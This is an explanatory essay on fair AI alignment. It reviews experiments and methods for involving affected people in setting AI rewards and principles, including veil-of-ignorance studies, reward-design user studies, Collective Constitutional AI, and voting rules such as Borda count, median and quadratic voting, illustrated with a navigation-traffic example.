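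Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They criticise two common goals for AI systems, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless. In their view, these goals give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and they don't justify a system's actions to the people they affect. The navigation company could truthfully tell the residents that its agent is helpful to drivers and honest about journey times, but this wouldn't explain why their street should carry the traffic. Gabriel and Keeling want principles that come from a fair process, so that the company could give the residents a justification that doesn't depend on their sharing its values.

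A fair decision can sometimes go against the strongest claim. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, defends respecting claims in proportion to their strength, with some randomness in the decision. Suppose a clinic's agent has one free appointment and two patients, with claims of strength 3 and 2. An agent that maximises the total strength of the claims it satisfies would choose the first patient every time. A lottery weighted by strength would give the second patient a 40 percent chance. If every clinic in a country used the same agent, the lottery would keep people with slightly weaker claims from losing everywhere. But the appointment would sometimes go to the patient with less need, which would be hard to defend if the stronger claim were a matter of life and death.

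Agreed principles also leave many decisions to the people who apply them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to recent findings that in a substantial share of preference data, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters to judges, who also interpret general rules, but argues that raters have excessive discretion and that nobody examines how they use it. Even if everyone agreed that an agent must not place "unreasonable burdens" on a street, one rater might accept 30 extra cars an hour and another 60. A fair process could produce more detailed rules and a way to appeal, but it would also need a list of participants, which raises the boundary problem again.

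### Experiments behind the veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested how real people choose when they don't know their position. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees for a bonus, with help from an AI assistant. Some fields had many more trees than others. In most of the studies, the other three players were bots that participants believed to be human.

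Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant, either helping the players who were worst off at the start or collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields. Some participants chose before they learned which field they had, and the rest chose afterwards. The table compares the two groups' odds of choosing to help the worst off.

| Study | People analysed | Main feature | Odds ratio, with 95 percent interval |
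|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 707 | Played as a real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 196 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect ($p = 0.21$) |

If half of the informed participants had chosen to help the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 percent of those behind the veil had done so. It doesn't mean that 2.6 times as many people made the choice. The two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect than the first study, whose estimate is very imprecise.

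Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field at random and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst off but would now gain by switching, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. Choices to maximise the harvest were no more stable when made behind the veil, at 29 and 33 percent. The overall difference in stability appeared in the first three studies but not in the last two. The extra round was hypothetical, so people who kept their principle didn't lose any money.

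In every study except the fourth, participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when explaining their first choice. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 percent for attitudes to risk and even less for political views. But participants gave these explanations after seeing the outcome, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

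The experiments are good evidence that people choose differently when they know their own position. A developer that sets its own agent's reward is like a participant who already knows which field is hers. That is a reason to distrust even the developer's sincere judgment of what is fair, and to settle principles before people know who will gain from them.

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that evidence like theirs can inform the question of whether helping the worst off is right, but can't settle it. People can hold a stable view that is unjust, and the veil doesn't always lead them to favour the worst off. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman found that reasoning behind the veil made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save a larger number. People's choices also depend on the options they are given. In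 experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, many groups preferred to guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total, an option Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer. The fifth study suggests that wording may matter too, though it was small enough to have missed a real effect.

The participants' choices also can't bind anyone else. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical agreement isn't a contract, and the choices of 2,101 people in Britain don't mean that residents who never took part have agreed to anything. Everyone the assistant could help or neglect was in the group of four, so the experiment didn't test whether people behind a veil would think to protect someone outside the group, such as a person living beside the fields.

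## How affected people can take part in setting the reward

Suppose the navigation company invites the street's residents to help set its agent's reward. The residents know what the traffic does to their sleep, but the reward has to be a numerical formula. Researchers have found that even people with training often get such formulas wrong.

### Experts and a thirsty agent

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course on it, though most were still students. They had an hour to train a simulated agent that moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The task was to keep it from being hungry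 for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants set the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

The reward was supposed to work wherever the food and water were. When they were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of participants had written a reward whose best policy did the task properly. When they were in opposite corners, only 47 percent had. One participant chose these numbers:

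| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

This ranking of situations looks sensible, but it can make drinking and never eating the best policy. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 a step forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Eating earns 0.7 a step more than drinking, but only for about ten steps before thirst returns, so the gain is about 7. On the walk back, hungry and thirsty, the agent earns 1.3 a step less than it would by staying at the water, a loss of nearly 12.

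Most participants (83 percent) chose numbers by asking how good each situation was, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Residents of the street would probably make the same mistake, since it is natural to ask how bad noise is.

A reward can also work well with one training method and badly with another. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well the resulting agents did the task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking bore almost no relation to the old one. Of the 22 human designers who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Residents might therefore approve a formula and still get an agent they didn't expect, because an engineer later changed a setting they had never seen.

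This was one toy problem, so we can't infer much about real products from the percentages. But the participants had an easier task than people setting a reward for a city's traffic would, because they had only four numbers to choose and everyone agreed on the goal.

### People without training

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen of them watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a driverless car collecting a passenger. They then tried to specify each behaviour as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by giving points for taking particular actions when particular facts were true.

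About 47 percent of participants' rewards produced the behaviour in the video, compared with 18 percent of their goals. The figure for goals was low largely because people mistakenly listed things that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase. When the researchers added animations showing which facts had stopped being true, five new participants got 73 percent of goals and 67 percent of rewards right. In a third version, with 15 people and a simpler kind of reward, both figures were 67 percent. Participants still preferred goals, and in the main study rewards took them almost twice as long as goals.

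Another 15 people read a finished goal or reward and picked the matching video from three options. They were right 93 percent of the time for goals and 91 percent for rewards, compared with the third they would have got right by guessing. The tasks were easy, but the result suggests that people can check a reward more reliably than they can write one. If so, the navigation company would learn more by showing residents what a proposed reward would do to their street than by asking them to write a formula.

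Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Their participants were also reproducing behaviour the researchers had chosen, so the study tests whether people can express a desired behaviour as points, but not whether they can decide how much noise a saved minute is worth.

### Questions instead of formulas

People can help set a reward without choosing numbers, by answering a chatbot's questions about examples. The chatbot built for *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) shows a person a few clips of an agent and asks whether each fits a value such as respect, and why. It then guesses the person's reasons, suggests other things to consider, and asks about a clip that is hard for it to classify. A language model uses the conversation to score new clips, giving 1 if the behaviour fits the person's view and 0 if it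 doesn't.

Blair and colleagues tested this on people from their own university. The baseline was the same system without the guided reflection. They also trained ordinary neural networks on 30 examples that each participant had labelled.

| | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Question | Is an agent that picks apples near its neighbours' orchards respectful? | Should a driverless car stay on course or swerve, when either will kill someone? |
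| Accuracy after guided dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy of the baseline | 59% | 53% |
| Separate network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everybody | 48% | 77% |

In the study of respect, people disagreed so much that a model trained on their pooled answers did no better than chance. They used twelve different criteria, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard or cleared its own rubbish first, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set. In the driving study they agreed more, and the ordinary networks easily beat the dialogue, though they needed many more examples from each person. With nine participants, the size of the dialogue's lead over the baseline is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 27 points. Blair and colleagues also didn't train an agent on any of these rewards.

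Several participants said that the chatbot's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. That may be a sign of useful reflection, but it gives influence to whoever designs the suggestions. A navigation company's chatbot could invite residents to think about the time drivers save without ever mentioning asthma.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a more systematic procedure for non-experts. People first list objectives and ask why each one matters until they reach something basic. For example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, which they can measure in seconds. They then work out which measurements influence which others, so that an algorithm can pick the set that covers every objective and takes the fewest resources to measure. Finally, they set the weights by answering "would you rather" questions about invented trips.

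Suppose the reward is again minutes saved minus $w$ times noise, with $w$ between 0 and 10. In the last step, a person compares two trips that would be equally good at $w = 5$, and their answer rules out half the range. After five such questions, each halving what remains, the range is about 0.3 wide. With more terms in the reward, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

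Every question concerns only weights that earlier answers have left possible, so the answers can never contradict each other. That is convenient when one person answers, but in a group it could hide disagreement. If a driver answers first and puts $w$ below 5, a resident whose figure is 8 can only push it back up towards 5, and the record will not show that she disagreed. Shi and Knox report no test with people. Their driving example ends up with a list of time, cost, collisions and the passenger's discomfort. A resident who took part in the first step would presumably have added noise.

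### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried to involve many more people. They asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how they used the replies to train a model.

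The 1,002 participants roughly matched American adults in age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't cover it. They also screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. The filter may have excluded a lot of people, since only 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT that March. People who have never heard of generative AI can still be affected by it, for example when a tenant receives a letter from a landlord's AI agent. The sample also left out children and everyone outside the United States.

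Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That was a fair reason for a chatbot in 2023, but an agent that can send emails could report a crime, so moderators today would have to consider the suggestion on its merits.

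To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups who vote alike, and in this case it found two. The score of a statement $s$ is the product, over the groups $g$, of the estimated chance that a member agrees with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. If 95 percent of the large group and 40 percent of the small one agree with a statement, 84 percent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.38. A statement with 75 percent support in both groups scores 0.56, so it ranks higher despite having fewer supporters. This gives a minority some protection against being outvoted.

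Huang and colleagues accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest accepted score was 0.723, which means about 85 percent agreement in each of the two groups if both support a statement equally. They chose this cut-off partly so that the existing training method would work without changes, and they acknowledge that another would have been just as defensible.

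They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing to answer. But they had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution, so we can't tell how much of the difference reflects what participants wanted.

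Anthropic decided how to use the result. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The public's known contribution to the product is much smaller than its contribution to the experimental model, whose rules it wrote.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank possible answers to difficult prompts and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with the ones its Model Spec implied, and the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI's staff drafted possible amendments. They adopted some and turned down or postponed others, including one to give the models more freedom to write political messages tailored to particular audiences. The immediate result was a revised Model Spec, which doesn't show how much the models'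 behaviour changed.

OpenAI's refusal to adopt everything isn't necessarily a fault, because a company should be able to reject a suggestion that most participants favour if it would harm people outside the survey. But a company that can reject any suggestion is only consulting participants, and it should tell them so when it invites them.

OpenAI's survey and Anthropic's project also asked the general public about a general chatbot. Surveying the general public is a poor way to find the few people whom a particular agent harms. If the navigation company surveyed 1,000 random residents of a city of a million, there would be a 90 percent chance that none lived on the affected street.

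### Training a mechanism on votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind used people's votes as the reward. Four players each received coins, often with one getting more than the others. They could keep their coins or put some into a shared fund, which grew by 60 percent before a mechanism divided it among them. Players tried two mechanisms and voted for the one they preferred.

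Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the three poorer players have 2 each and put in everything. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6. Three simple rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to the coins a player put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins a player put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

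The researchers trained simulated players to imitate how real people had played and voted. They used reinforcement learning to find a mechanism that won as many of the simulated votes as possible, and then tested it on new groups of people. A majority preferred it to each of the three simple rules. The mechanism compensated players who had started with less and gave little to anyone who put in only a small part of what they had.

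Here, unlike in the two consultations, everyone who lived with the mechanism could vote on it, and their preferences fed directly into training. But the researchers still designed the game, chose the rules the mechanism would compete against, and made winning votes the objective. That objective has a weakness, because three poorer players can outvote a rich one. Few people will worry about a rich player losing some coins, but the same method would favour three noisy neighbours over one who needs to sleep. Koster and colleagues recognised this danger of a tyranny of the majority. The game also had no outsiders, so the results don't show how a vote-winning mechanism affects people without a vote.

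### Borda counting in reward models

Koster's players compared two mechanisms at a time. With three or more options, even a fair count of honest votes can go wrong. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people hold.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
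- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority votes between pairs of options fail because they may not produce a ranking, as when the three districts' votes on speed, quiet and fuel use formed a cycle. Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings, so it doesn't rule out adding up everyone's gains and losses. But that requires comparing one person's gains and losses with another's, which Robbins doubted anyone could do scientifically.

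A reward model that learns from many raters also has to give up one of these conditions. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed which one in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) by proving that standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting method that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another.

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot for pavements and asks 100 people to rank three ways the robot could behave around pedestrians: keep going fast, slow down, or stop until everyone has passed. The 55 customers rank these fast, slow, stop. The 45 pedestrians rank them slow, stop, fast, because they would rather have a robot that stops and blocks the pavement than a fast one.

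| Option | Preferred to fast by | Preferred to slow by | Preferred to stop by | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Slow | 45 | – | 100 | 145 |
| Stop | 45 | 0 | – | 45 |

Fitting the usual loss to these comparisons gives slow a score 0.53 higher than fast, and fast a score 0.99 higher than stop. The reward model predicts that 63 percent of people would choose slow over fast, but only 45 percent do. The best-fitting model correctly predicts the total number of comparisons each option wins, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Options with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda counts. This assumes that people compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each option any score.

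If the company had not asked about stopping, fast would have beaten slow by 55 to 45. Adding an option that nobody ranks first changes which behaviour the robot learns, which breaks Arrow's third condition. Whoever picks the options for people to compare can therefore influence the outcome without changing any votes.

In this example the Borda count helps the minority, because it favours a compromise that the majority finds tolerable. But it does so only if the minority is large enough. If only 10 of the 100 people were pedestrians, fast would win by 180 points to 110. With these rankings, pedestrians need to make up more than a third of the participants.

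Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that people may be judging by different standards. The developer could then avoid answers that some people would hate, though somebody would have to decide how much weight to give the low end of the range.

### Reasons to misreport

The customers could do better by lying. If all 55 pretend to like stopping more than slowing down, fast keeps its 110 points, stop rises to 100, and slow drops to 90. The robot then learns to go fast, as the customers want. But if the pedestrians expect this and put stop first, stop wins with 145 points, and the customers get the option they like least.

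In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved that if a voting rule doesn't rely on chance and any of three or more options could win, either one voter dictates the result or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Paid raters usually have little reason to lie, since they won't live with the result. People who will live with it know more about the harm but also have more to gain from exaggerating it.

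Some ways of combining people's answers are harder to exploit than others. Suppose a panel of five has to choose how much weight the reward gives to noise, and the members' honest figures are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. The average is 4. If the last member claims 28 instead of 8, the average rises to 8, which is what she wanted. The median is 3 whether she claims 8 or 28, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. As long as each member prefers a result closer to her own figure, none of them can get a better result under the median by lying. But the median ignores how much each member has at stake. If two members live beside the road and three don't, the median will always be a figure that at least one of the three finds acceptable, however bad the noise gets.

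Organisers can also rely less on opinions by measuring what they can. If they measured noise with a meter, for example, anyone's incentive to exaggerate wouldn't affect the reading, and residents would need to decide only how much a given level of noise matters.

### A small group that bears most of the harm

Even if the organisers follow the all-affected principle and invite all 100 residents of the street, the 900 drivers can outvote them.

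Group-aware consensus can fail to protect the people who suffer the harm, because Polis forms its groups from voting patterns. Suppose it divides drivers and residents into two groups by their general views on technology, and residents make up a tenth of each group. A proposal that every driver supports and every resident opposes would score $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, above the 0.723 that was enough in Anthropic's experiment. If the organisers put the residents in their own group, the same proposal would score zero.

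That would amount to a veto for the residents, at least when they all agree. A veto is the strongest protection for a small group and suits severe harms such as injury. Like the Pareto test, it also lets people block a change over a trivial loss. Organisers could therefore limit it to proposals that push noise above a certain level, or let residents delay a change instead of blocking it. The British House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year but usually can't stop them.

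Separate panels give both sides a reason to bargain. Switzerland requires majorities of both voters and cantons to amend its constitution, and the navigation company could similarly require majorities of both drivers and residents. Under the version of the agent that avoids the street at night, each driver gains 0.9 units and each resident loses 1, so the residents' panel would have no reason to accept it as it stands. But if the units are pounds and each driver pays 12 pence a week into a fund for residents, each resident gets £1.08 and comes out 8 pence ahead. Each driver still gains 78 pence, so both panels could agree.

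A panel represents its group only if the people most affected can attend. Meetings on weekday afternoons would suit retired homeowners better than a tenant who works nights and sleeps during the day, although she may suffer most from the traffic. It would help to pay panel members and to collect answers from people who can't come. The panel also needs to see the measured effects on the street and be able to reopen the decision when the company retrains the agent.

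Weighted voting allows a decision even when the panels are not unanimous. Weighting each person's vote by their stake would still let the drivers win, as they do when gains and losses are simply added up. The residents would win only if each of their votes counted for more than nine drivers' votes, though each resident loses only five times as much as a driver gains.

Quadratic voting lets people choose their own weights. Everybody gets the same budget of credits to spend across many issues, and casting $n$ votes on one issue uses $n^2$ credits. With a budget of 100 credits, a resident who cares only about the street can cast 10 votes on it, while a driver with other concerns might cast one. If 100 residents and 900 drivers voted this way, the residents would win by 1,000 votes to 900. The method works less well if the drivers organise, because they could reverse the result by casting two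 votes each, which would use only four credits per driver. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used a version of quadratic voting in 2019 to rank bills competing for money.

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh food charity to combine the views of different groups, giving each group a weight. Donors, volunteers, staff and organisations that receive food each helped build models of how they would allocate donations. For each new donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. Participants also said how much each group's view should count, and gave the charity's staff the most weight. When the researchers tested the system on past donations, it sent more food to poorer areas without making volunteers drive further.

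Conditions were favourable at the charity because everyone involved wanted the food to reach people who needed it, and the organisation was small enough to know whom to ask. A navigation company would have to deal with people who want opposite things, and it has a commercial reason to side with its customers. Residents could rely more on a panel if the company had to have the panel's consent to get something it needs, such as a city's permission to use live traffic-signal data.
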